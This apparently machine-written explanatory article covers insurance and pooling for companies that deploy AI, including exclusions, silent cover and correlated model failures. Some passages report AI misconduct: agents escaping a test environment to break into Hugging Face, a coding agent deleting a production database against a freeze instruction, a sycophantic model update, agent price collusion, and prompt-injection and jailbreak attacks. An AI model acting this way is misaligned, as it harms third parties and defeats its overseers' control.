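# Shared insurance and auditing bodies for companies that deploy AI

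## Who bears the losses from deployed AI today

Shared insurance and auditing bodies are institutions through which companies jointly pay for, guard against or keep records of failures that could happen to any of them. Shipowners, banks and nuclear operators have long used such bodies, and insurers and researchers have proposed similar ones for artificial intelligence. Their members would mainly be deployers, meaning companies that use an AI system in their own business or product, whoever built the underlying model. A deployer whose system causes harm can pay for it alone, shift the cost to another party by contract, or share it with other companies. Whether sharing would make failures that hit many deployers at once rarer or smaller depends partly on who pays for AI failures now and how much of that cost anyone has knowingly agreed to carry.

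*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy it had made up. The passenger sued and won, and Air Canada had to honour the discount. The airline, as deployer, bore the loss, but others might have. The passenger would have borne it by not suing, or if the airline had been insolvent. If Air Canada had bought the chatbot from an application developer, a firm that builds a product on top of another company's model, it might have claimed against the developer under the purchase contract. The developer could then have sought compensation from its model provider, the company that builds a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. Any of the three companies might also have had insurance that covers such mistakes.

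Model providers accept some of their customers' losses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud include indemnities (contractual promises to pay certain costs that a customer incurs) in their terms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these indemnities as narrow. They mainly limit what a customer might spend on defending claims about intellectual property or model output, and they apply only if the customer has followed the provider's terms. Providers will not accept open-ended liability for whatever their customers build. Such an indemnity would probably have been little help to an airline that had to honour an invented discount.

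The party that first bears an AI loss varies from case to case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google, which is both the deployer and the model provider. The company alleges that Google's AI Overviews feature invented a lawsuit against it and that customers cancelled their contracts. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after an instruction to freeze all changes. That is a first-party loss, because the damage is to the user's own systems and occurs whether or not anyone sues. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, groups the engineering firm Arup with Air Canada, but Arup was the victim of somebody else's AI rather than a deployer. Fraudsters used deepfakes of its executives to extract about $25 million.

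### The terms of an insurance contract

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and promises to pay losses of a stated kind. The deductible is the first part of a loss, which the insured company pays itself. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a loss L, a deductible D and a limit M that applies above the deductible, the insurer pays the smaller of L − D and M, or nothing when L is below D.

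Suppose a deployer's insurance policy has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $10 million, and an error in its system costs its customers $14 million. The insurer pays $10 million and the deployer owes the remaining $4 million. If the deployer can find only $2.5 million, the customers bear the last $1.5 million. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award against it. The part it cannot pay gives it no reason to be careful. Insurers can also bear only limited losses, so they buy reinsurance, which covers losses above the amount they choose to keep.

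Insurance also creates two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that a company has less incentive to take care when somebody else pays for its losses. A deployer that will never pay more than its deductible has less reason to employ people to check what its chatbot promises. Adverse selection means that riskier companies tend to be keener to buy cover when everyone is charged the same price. If half of an insurer's customers can expect losses of $20,000 a year and the other half $100,000, a single premium of $60,000 covers the average loss but gives the safer half a reason to leave. Once they leave, the average rises to $100,000. The usual remedy is a risk-rated premium, which depends on how risky the insurer judges each customer to be. The insurer can set one only if it can tell safer customers from riskier ones.

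That is hard for AI systems. An underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure and at what price, would want to know whether a system recommends actions or carries them out, how much a human oversees it, and who in the company is responsible for it. Trout and colleagues observe that companies often fill in insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, some through misunderstanding and some on purpose.

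### What the different institutions pool

In a financial pool, many parties pay to cover the losses of any one of them, through either a common fund or a common assessment. Other bodies share inspections or information but do not cover losses.

| Institution | Who stands behind it | What it pools | What it does after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insurer | Investors | Money from customers with no other tie to one another | Pays up to the policy limit |
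| Mutual | The parties it insures | Money, and often inspection of members | Pays from members' premiums; some mutuals also charge members afterwards |
| Captive | One company (pure captive) or several (group captive) that it insures | Money, but across companies only in a group captive | Pays from what its owners have set aside |
| Reinsurance pool | Participating insurers | Money, for claims that insurers have already taken on | Repays insurers for losses above what they keep |
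| Shared audit body | An industry, its insurers or an independent organisation | Inspection: common standards and people to check them | Pays nothing; can revise the standard or withdraw a certificate |
| Shared incident database | Its contributors or a public agency | Information about failures and near misses | Pays nothing; records what happened |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers, sometimes with a later levy on the industry | Money, above what private insurers and pools can bear | Pays once losses pass a threshold set in law |

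Real institutions combine these functions. A mutual that inspects its members and studies their claims pools all three. A pure captive pools nothing between companies, since it only sets aside one firm's money for that firm's own losses. American insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and it provided them with shared inspection without taking on any of their claims. Nothing in the table is specific to AI, and the mutuals that some authors propose for AI companies would be a new use of an existing kind of insurer. In late 2026, a deployer with any cover for AI failures has most likely bought it from an ordinary insurer, often without either side having discussed AI.

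### Silent cover

Silent cover is coverage of AI losses under an ordinary policy that neither names nor excludes them. Four kinds of policy matter most. Commercial general liability (CGL) pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain wrongs such as defamation, which insurers group as "personal and advertising injury". Errors and omissions (E&O) pays for mistakes in professional or technical services. Cyber policies cover break-ins and data loss, and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies cover suits against a company's leaders. National Law Review's *Client Alert* gives examples of silent cover: a cyber policy might pay for a data breach through an AI tool, and an E&O policy might pay for the failure of a service that relies on AI. Air Canada's loss was purely financial, so of these policies only E&O might have covered it, and a single discounted fare would hardly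 reach a large company's deductible.

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was in silent cover. The figure comes from Aon, an insurance broker, although PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) credits it to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that led the work by Trout and colleagues. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from the autumn of 2026 reprinted in Hindustan Times, applies the figure to all insured AI risks, not just those from agents. Nobody can measure such a share well, because insurers that do not ask their customers about AI cannot add up what they have promised to cover. The figure is best treated as a broker's estimate that nearly all of the exposure is silent.

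Deployers can benefit from insurance policies that don't mention AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that many traditional policies promise broad cover and have no AI-specific exclusion, so it may matter little that AI caused the loss. But deployers are left uncertain about whether a claim will be covered. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports a warning that policies that don't address AI could lead to disputed claims across cyber, errors and omissions (E&O), and third-party risks.

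A break-in in July 2026 illustrates the uncertainty about who bears these losses. AI agents developed by OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, examines how each side's insurance would apply. The victim is fairly well covered, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The company that ran the agents is less well covered. Its cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on somebody else's systems, and its errors and omissions (E&O) policy generally requires an allegation that the company itself did something wrong, which is hard to make when software acted without instructions.

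Insurers that provide silent cover have charged nothing for the AI part of the risk. Trout and colleagues add that AI claims are scattered over many kinds of policy, so no team is well placed to learn from them. They also compare two surveys. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, by Deloitte, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The gap may mean that underwriters are too optimistic, but the surveys put different questions to different people, and a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature policy on agents.

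AIUC sells AI insurance, so it benefits if deployers and insurers take these warnings seriously. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that some industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new insurance products. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, responded that legal liability had deterred larger companies from using AI, and that they could not adopt it until someone had quantified the risk. The criticism applies most to AIUC's forecasts, such as its estimate that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the wider economy trillions. The existence of silent cover is less open to this criticism because lawyers who represent policyholders describe it in much the same way.

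### Exclusions

Insurers have started to end the silence by writing AI out of their policies. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most US commercial insurers use, introduced three optional clauses in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives the company's own description of them:

- CG 40 47 removes CGL cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
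- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury part. A deployer with this clause would lose its cover for a defamatory chatbot answer and keep it for a physical injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

None of the three would have applied to Air Canada's loss, which involved no injury, damage or defamation. For losses within their scope, much depends on the exact wording. Bloomberg Law contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular harm with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output. The second wording may exclude losses in which AI played only an incidental part.

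AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies, according to aicentral. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would cover claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims about products that merely incorporate it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option to do so later.

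It is unclear how many deployers have lost cover. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for commercial general liability (CGL) policies in 49 states. A filing makes a clause available to an insurer but does not add it to any customer's policy, so the published counts are easy to misread. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number of records as "in force", and *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026), by the same writer, makes a stronger claim in its title. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so some filings reflect routine more than intent. In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the clauses, did not know how many insurers were adopting them,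 and Bloomberg Law refers to a "limited rollout". On this evidence, most US insurers could withdraw CGL cover for generative AI, but nobody has published a reliable count of those that have.

The latest reports suggest that AI exclusions are more common in some types of insurance policy than in others. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through commercial general liability (CGL) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. The same month, Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, relayed a similar warning from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI and so also has a product to sell. In cyber insurance, by contrast, Stewarts found in December that insurers had not yet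 widely adopted exclusions that would affect a victim in Hugging Face's position, and expected brokers and customers to resist any attempt to introduce them.

Brokers have begun to resist AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, wrote to leading insurers in the autumn that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would recommend that clients seek cover elsewhere if an insurer did so. Lam defends the clauses by arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents. Older exclusions may matter more in practice. Bloomberg Law advises companies to worry first about those for cyber events, professional services or contractual liability, which insurers can invoke against an AI claim without mentioning AI.

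### Policies that name AI

A small market sells affirmative cover, which explicitly insures AI losses. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has offered aiSure since 2018. A company guarantees to its customers that an AI model will perform to a stated standard, and Munich Re pays up to $50 million if the company has to honour the guarantee. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers, in these cases largely from the Lloyd's market, carry the risk. According to Leung and colleagues, Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against the AIUC-1 standard. Testudo began underwriting for mid-sized companies in January 2026.

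Larger insurers have added narrower products. HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. One example it gives is a chatbot-generated installation guide that leads to water damage. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act if the customer can show it followed the Act's governance rules.

These limits would be ample for a case like Air Canada's. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate deployments will need between $500 million and $5 billion of cover, one or two orders of magnitude more than these limits provide. The biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that such a policy "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

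The policy wording also leaves gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a model that the customer has declared in advance, used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, a description that fits most large language models. Several products are also surplus-lines policies, which insurers sell outside the ordinary state licensing system and which protect the buyer differently if the insurer fails.

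Far more companies say they want AI insurance than have bought it. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Yet Kenneally says that most companies have not bought an AI policy. The reason may be that existing policies still appear to cover AI, and few companies will pay twice for the same protection. Munich Re's head of AI insurance therefore expects the AI exclusions to create "repurchase demand".

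### A map of claimed cover

Leung and colleagues produced the most detailed survey of this market, comparing 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The threats, which include invented output, poisoned training data and deepfake fraud, came mostly from published security catalogues. Of the 26, 14 were products that name AI, six were older lines such as cyber and errors and omissions, and six were exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as affirmative, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to find sources and check consistency, settled disagreements by discussion, and gave doubtful cases the more cautious code.

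The researchers found no public position for 969 combinations. They coded 243 of the other 461 (52.7%) as affirmative, 127 (27.5%) as silent and 91 (19.7%) as excluded. Insurers had mostly specialised by type of loss. Munich Re, for instance, specialised in models whose performance decays, and Coalition in deepfakes. AIUC claimed to cover the most threats, 44 of the 55, followed by Coalition's cyber policy with 41, Armilla with 30 and Testudo with 22. One WR Berkley exclusion applied to 39 threats.

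All these figures are based on what insurers say in public. If a product page stated that a policy covers hallucination, the coders marked it as affirmatively covered without seeing the contract, so the researchers call their count an upper bound. They read Verisk's exclusions narrowly, coding only three threats as excluded, although a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more. Both choices may make coverage look broader than it is under the contracts. The study contains no data on paid claims because no insurer has published the loss history of its AI products.

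The 52.7% is consistent with Aon's estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent. Leung and colleagues gave every combination equal weight, so a start-up's new policy counts as much as the entire cyber insurance market, and more than half of the items on their list were AI products to begin with. Aon estimated where the exposure lies, and nearly all of a market's AI risk can sit in policies that do not name AI even when many products do.

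The cover on offer also does not match the losses that people report. A companion paper matched the same 55 threats to 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the gradual decay in performance that Munich Re insures, had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had only three affirmative codes. Public records probably miss drift because a model's slow decline does not make the news, so the comparison is weaker evidence about drift than about deepfakes.

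The failure of a widely used model would do most damage by causing claims from many policyholders at once, and no product in the study explicitly covers those combined claims. Trout and colleagues want AI insurance to grow but advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now.

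## How one AI failure reaches many deployers

An AI failure can reach many deployers in three ways. First, they may all depend on one component, such as a model or a cloud service, that fails. Engineers call such a component a single point of failure. Second, they may use different components that have the same weakness, or face the same outside shock, such as a court ruling that widens liability. Third, a failure may begin at one deployer and cascade to others through interactions between their systems.

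All three create accumulation risk, an insurer's exposure to a single event that triggers many claims. Leung and colleagues think dependence on a few models is the only new obstacle to insuring AI. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but could not easily price a provider's mistake that hit many customers at once.

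### When a shared component fails

Suppose hundreds of companies have built chatbots on the same model, and the provider releases an update that is quicker to promise customers what they ask for. The chatbots all change on the same day, although the companies changed nothing and had each tested the old version. Some start to offer refunds that don't exist, as Air Canada's did. The claims go to dozens of insurers under several kinds of policy, and it may take weeks for anyone to notice that they have the same cause.

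A milder version of this happened in 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, to be more flattering and agreeable. According to Trout and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, for example in reinforcing people's delusions. The episode is good evidence that an undesirable change can reach everyone who uses a model before the provider reverses it. It is weaker evidence about insured losses, since Trout and colleagues report none. They also point out that when a provider retires a model, the risks could change at once for many businesses that rely on it.

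Software built on top of a model can be a single point of failure too. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications rather than building them, up from 53% a year earlier. Companies that buy the same application share its faults. Researchers discovered a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have leaked customer records. Leung and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker's hidden instructions take effect without the user clicking anything. Trout and colleagues note that security researchers found most documented flaws of this kind before anyone exploited them at scale.

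A cloud outage could stop the AI systems of two deployers that use different applications and different models, if both systems ran in the data centres that failed.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Tully and colleagues surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US companies and estimated that three providers receive 88% of what companies spend on using models through their own software, with 40% going to Anthropic, 27% to OpenAI and 21% to Google. Trout and colleagues base their claim that three providers account for over 80% of deployments on this survey, but its figures are shares of spending, not deployments. They also list the percentage of agents that rely on these three providers among the things nobody systematically tracks.

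Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and got a different ranking. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of spending. The same executives expected OpenAI's share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, for a total of 89%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The two investors have opposite interests and disagree about which company leads, but they agree closely on the three companies' combined share.

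The combined share overstates how much a single fault could affect, because the three companies run separate models. A fault at the largest provider would affect 40% of spending by one estimate and 56% by the other. It could affect a larger share of companies than of spending, since many companies use several providers. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production, though some perhaps only for minor tasks.

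Trout and colleagues say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking on which AI agents run. But the usual source for such figures, Synergy Research Group, measures revenue from all cloud infrastructure, not capacity for AI. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the three companies' share rising from 61% to 63% over two years. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that their share was back to 61% by the third quarter of 2026, with 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. Concentration has barely changed, but the market's quarterly revenue grew from $107 billion to $167.7 billion over the preceding year, which means much more business now depends on the same three companies.

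### The CrowdStrike outage

No one has yet measured the losses from an AI failure that reached many deployers. The closest comparison is the outage of 19 July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon software receives frequent small updates that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's analysis found that one of these updates made the software look for a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20. Falcon then tried to read memory that it should not have, and because it ran at the core of the Windows operating system, Windows crashed too.

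CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing each time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines, banks and hospitals relied on some of these machines to operate. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million.

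Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies had high deductibles and low limits relative to their losses. These figures are modeled estimates rather than totals of claims paid, and they omit smaller companies and most companies outside the United States.

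The outage shows that market share can be a poor guide to damage. A product on fewer than one Windows machine in a hundred caused billions of dollars of losses because so many of its users were large organisations. It also shows that withdrawing a faulty update quickly may not end the losses. An AI model that runs on its provider's computers would be easier to fix, since nobody would have to visit each customer's machines. But a model that has started to give bad advice may go unnoticed for much longer than a crashed computer.

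### Different models with the same faults

A deployer can depend less on one provider by also using another company's model, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models do so. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

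Two existing sets of results on multiple-choice questions show how often AI models make the same mistake. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

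Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm data, the regression implies about 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, however, a shared company adds about seven points and a shared design about eight, while higher accuracy adds five. Buyers may also be unable to tell which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

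*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar results in a specialised field. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found only 160 that all of them got wrong. In both tests, all the models were wrong on the same question only 1% to 2% of the time. A second model will often be right when the first is wrong, but the deployer still needs a way to tell which one is right.

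These tests probably exaggerate the similarity. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that people would choose too, and a few may have an incorrect answer key, which would make good models appear to share an error. Random guessing is also a low standard of comparison. A shared mistake leads to correlated losses only if many deployers face the same question and act on the answer.

Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants received no interview from anyone, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants would have been unsuitable on any view, so the 20% is not an error rate. But if the models shared a bias against some group, members of that group might have discrimination claims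 against many employers, even though the employers had chosen different models.

### Shocks from outside

Deployers can suffer losses together even if they use unrelated models. Suppose an appeals court rules that companies are liable for falsehoods their chatbots invent about other businesses. Wolf River Electric is making a similar argument against Google. Every deployer in that court's jurisdiction would then face more claims, whichever model it used. Rulings often apply to past conduct as well, so insurers could owe money on policies they had priced under the old rule. Trout and colleagues say that parts of American liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of legal changes that insurers had not predicted. That precedent did not involve AI, but the insurance losses were real and widespread, whereas the technical examples are mostly demonstrations.

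Trout and colleagues give several examples of how one failure could reach many deployers. A universal jailbreak gets around the safeguards of many different models. Poisoned data could get into the training data of several developers' models. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, so a flaw in the standard would expose all of them.

A new model can also increase everyone's risk even if it has no flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If attackers obtained a model like that, even companies that used no AI would be easier to break into.

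### Failures that spread between deployers

In a cascade, one deployer's output becomes another's input. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might misread a price and order ten times the usual stock. The supplier's agent might then mistake the order for real demand and raise prices, leading other retailers' agents to order early and push prices up further. Every agent after the first may be working as its owner intended. The companies need not share a model or an AI supplier, although similar agents would be more likely to react the same way.

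Hammond and others, whose 2025 taxonomy Trout and colleagues adopt, distinguish three types of multi-agent failure:

- Miscoordination: agents fail to align their actions. The retailers' agents would all do better if they did not rush to order at the same time.
- Conflict: agents pursue incompatible goals. Two companies' agents might keep outbidding each other for the same scarce supplies.
- Collusion: agents cooperate against the interests of users or society. Competing sellers' agents might settle on high prices without anyone having told them to.

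Feedback loops can make these failures worse, because each agent's behaviour changes what the others do. Trout and colleagues compare the danger to bank runs and to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused.

Experiments have begun to produce some of this behaviour. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Shapira and others that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam, and each correctly judged it to be fake. They agreed with each other without checking independently, and became overconfident that their system was safe. The same habit could also reinforce a wrong judgement. The study also documented agents that conversed and collaborated for at least nine days without human oversight.

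An earlier feedback loop arose by accident in 2023, when people got Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing Chat then retrieved those posts as context in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. Researchers have also built malicious instructions that spread by themselves from one agent to the next. These routes can combine, since such an attack would exploit a common weakness and then spread as a cascade.

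None of these cases involved one deployer's agent causing a financial loss at another. The 2026 incidents in which laboratories' own agents broke into other organisations' systems come closer, because the harm crossed company boundaries. But those agents attacked their targets directly during tests, whereas a cascade between deployers would spread through ordinary business dealings. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people in the world study emergent multi-agent failures full-time, so evidence may be scarce partly because so little research has been done.

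### What limits the danger

According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup, so a failure at one provider would not take down every application that uses it. They give no figures, but surveys suggest that many companies could at least do this. In a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large firms that a16z cites, about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* also says that companies often use Anthropic's Claude alongside OpenAI's models. But these companies may not be able to replace one with the other, because they may use them for different tasks, such as Claude to write code and an OpenAI model to answer customers.

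A backup is most useful when the main model stops responding, since software can detect that and switch automatically. If the model instead gives plausible wrong answers, nothing may trigger the switch, and the backup may give some of the same wrong answers. If thousands of deployers switched at once, they could also overload the remaining providers. Trout and colleagues want the industry to standardise ways of rerouting this traffic. They say that model providers do not yet stay online as reliably as the large cloud companies.

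Providers also offer several families of models, such as fast, lightweight ones and slower ones that reason at length. Trout and colleagues argue that these families fail in different ways, so a fault in one would not affect all of a provider's customers. But Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, which suggests that this protection is only partial.

Fast patching may help more. Trout and colleagues point out that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses than a toxic product that people use for decades. This is a good argument about hidden flaws, but a patch cannot reverse a court ruling. The argument is also weaker for faulty updates, because rapid updating can deliver a new fault to everyone, as it did at CrowdStrike.

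The lack of a disaster so far is also some evidence against the more alarming claims. PYMNTS warns that one AI failure could become thousands of insurance claims, but gives no example. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist, who also thinks a single failure could affect many firms. In the four databases he examined, reported AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Eling cautions that the growth partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI, and that the numbers are not estimates of insured losses. A rise in separate incidents also would not show that single failures were affecting many companies at once.

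Trout and colleagues say that neither universal weaknesses nor multi-agent failures have yet caused a major loss. This is fairly credible, because AIUC, which led their work, would have had a commercial reason to publicise one. Smaller correlated losses may still have gone unnoticed. Most AI cover is silent, so a few hundred modest claims with a common cause could be spread across many ordinary policies without anyone connecting them. For now, insurers that explicitly cover AI limit their exposure to larger events by excluding widespread outages at model providers and keeping policy limits low.

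## What pooling does when losses come together

A member of a pool trades its own uncertain loss for a share of everyone's losses. If the losses are unrelated, that share is much easier to plan for, because a bad year for some members is an ordinary year for most of the others. The benefit shrinks when members tend to have bad years together.

Suppose 1,000 deployers form a pool, and each has a 2% chance every year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year for each deployer and $20 million for the pool. The standard deviation, which measures how far a result typically strays from its average, is $140,000 for one deployer on its own, seven times its expected loss.

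### The variance of a shared loss

Let s be the standard deviation of each member's loss, so the variance is s². Let r be the correlation between any two members' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If n members share their losses equally, each pays the average loss.

The variance of the total has n terms of s², one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each member paired with each of the others. Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n²:

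Variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

The first part, s²/n, comes from each member's separate luck. It shrinks toward zero as the pool grows, because one member's bad luck becomes a smaller share of the total. The second part comes from what the members have in common. It approaches rs² instead of zero, because each new member's loss is correlated with all the existing ones.

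With 1,000 unrelated deployers, the standard deviation of the pool's total loss is about $4.4 million, so a typical year costs between $15 million and $25 million. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about $44.5 million, more than twice the expected loss. Recruiting more members would barely help. In a pool of a million deployers, the standard deviation of each member's share would be $140 if the losses were unrelated, but about $44,000 if r = 0.1, which is about the same as in a pool of ten unrelated deployers. In general, a pool can never spread risk better than a pool of 1/r unrelated members.

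Nobody has measured r for AI losses. The example shows only that a correlation most people would call weak can remove most of the benefit of a large pool.

### When a shared model fails

Suppose the ordinary losses are unrelated, but all 1,000 deployers use the same model. Each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails in a way that costs every member a further $1 million. This adds $10 million to the expected annual loss, so the pool must collect $30 million a year to break even. A failure would cost the pool $1 billion, about 33 years of break-even premiums.

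Ordinary losses use up about $20 million of each year's premiums, leaving $10 million a year to save for a failure of the model. At that rate, saving $1 billion would take a century, and the chance that the model fails at least once during that time is 63%.

This rare event raises the correlation between members' losses from 0 to about 0.34, but the pool probably couldn't detect it from its records. There is a 90% chance of no failure in ten years, and during those years the losses would look unrelated. An insurer that set its price from past claims would then charge $20,000 and appear to break even. Trout and colleagues argue that models based on past claims will lag behind AI because the technology changes so fast. Such models could also miss a shared failure even if the technology never changed.

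A pool could hold less money and instead charge its members after a loss, which insurers call a retrospective premium. That works when some members have had a loss and others have not. If the shared model fails, each of the 1,000 members is owed $1 million and must contribute $1 million, so each pays for its own loss.

### Splitting members among providers

Suppose instead that the members are split equally among three model providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failure. The expected loss is still $30 million a year, but the standard deviation of the shock part falls from about $99 million to about $57 million. A provider now fails about once in 34 years rather than once in 100, but the resulting bill is usually $333 million rather than $1 billion. Retrospective premiums also become useful, because the two-thirds of members unaffected by a failure can help pay for the rest.

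Insurers of natural disasters can spread their risk across regions, because a hurricane in Florida does not damage buildings in Japan. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, argues that spreading cover across regions and industries does not work for AI, because companies everywhere use functionally identical systems. The closest equivalent for a pool of AI deployers is to cover companies that use different AI providers.

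The real market is already divided in this way. If deployers were split among providers in the same proportions as spending in Tully and colleagues' survey, with 40%, 27% and 21% at the three largest, the standard deviation of the shock would be between $52 million and $54 million, depending on how the remaining 12% was divided. That is slightly lower than with three equal groups, although the largest single failure would cost $400 million.

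The weak point is the assumption that providers fail independently. A jailbreak that works on every model, or a court ruling that affects every chatbot, would hit all three groups at once. If a quarter of each provider's failures were of this kind, the standard deviation would rise from $57 million to about $71 million, and the pool would again face a $1 billion bill about once in 400 years. Splitting members among providers would still help, but it would not protect the pool against failures that affect every provider at once.

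### What it costs to be able to pay

A pool whose premiums cover only its expected losses will not have enough money in a very bad year. The shortfall must come from capital, which owners or investors put up in advance and may lose. Suppose a regulator requires the pool to be able to pay all its claims in 199 years out of 200, and investors want 8% a year for risking their capital, on top of what safe investments would earn them. Premiums must then cover expected claims plus 8% of the capital.

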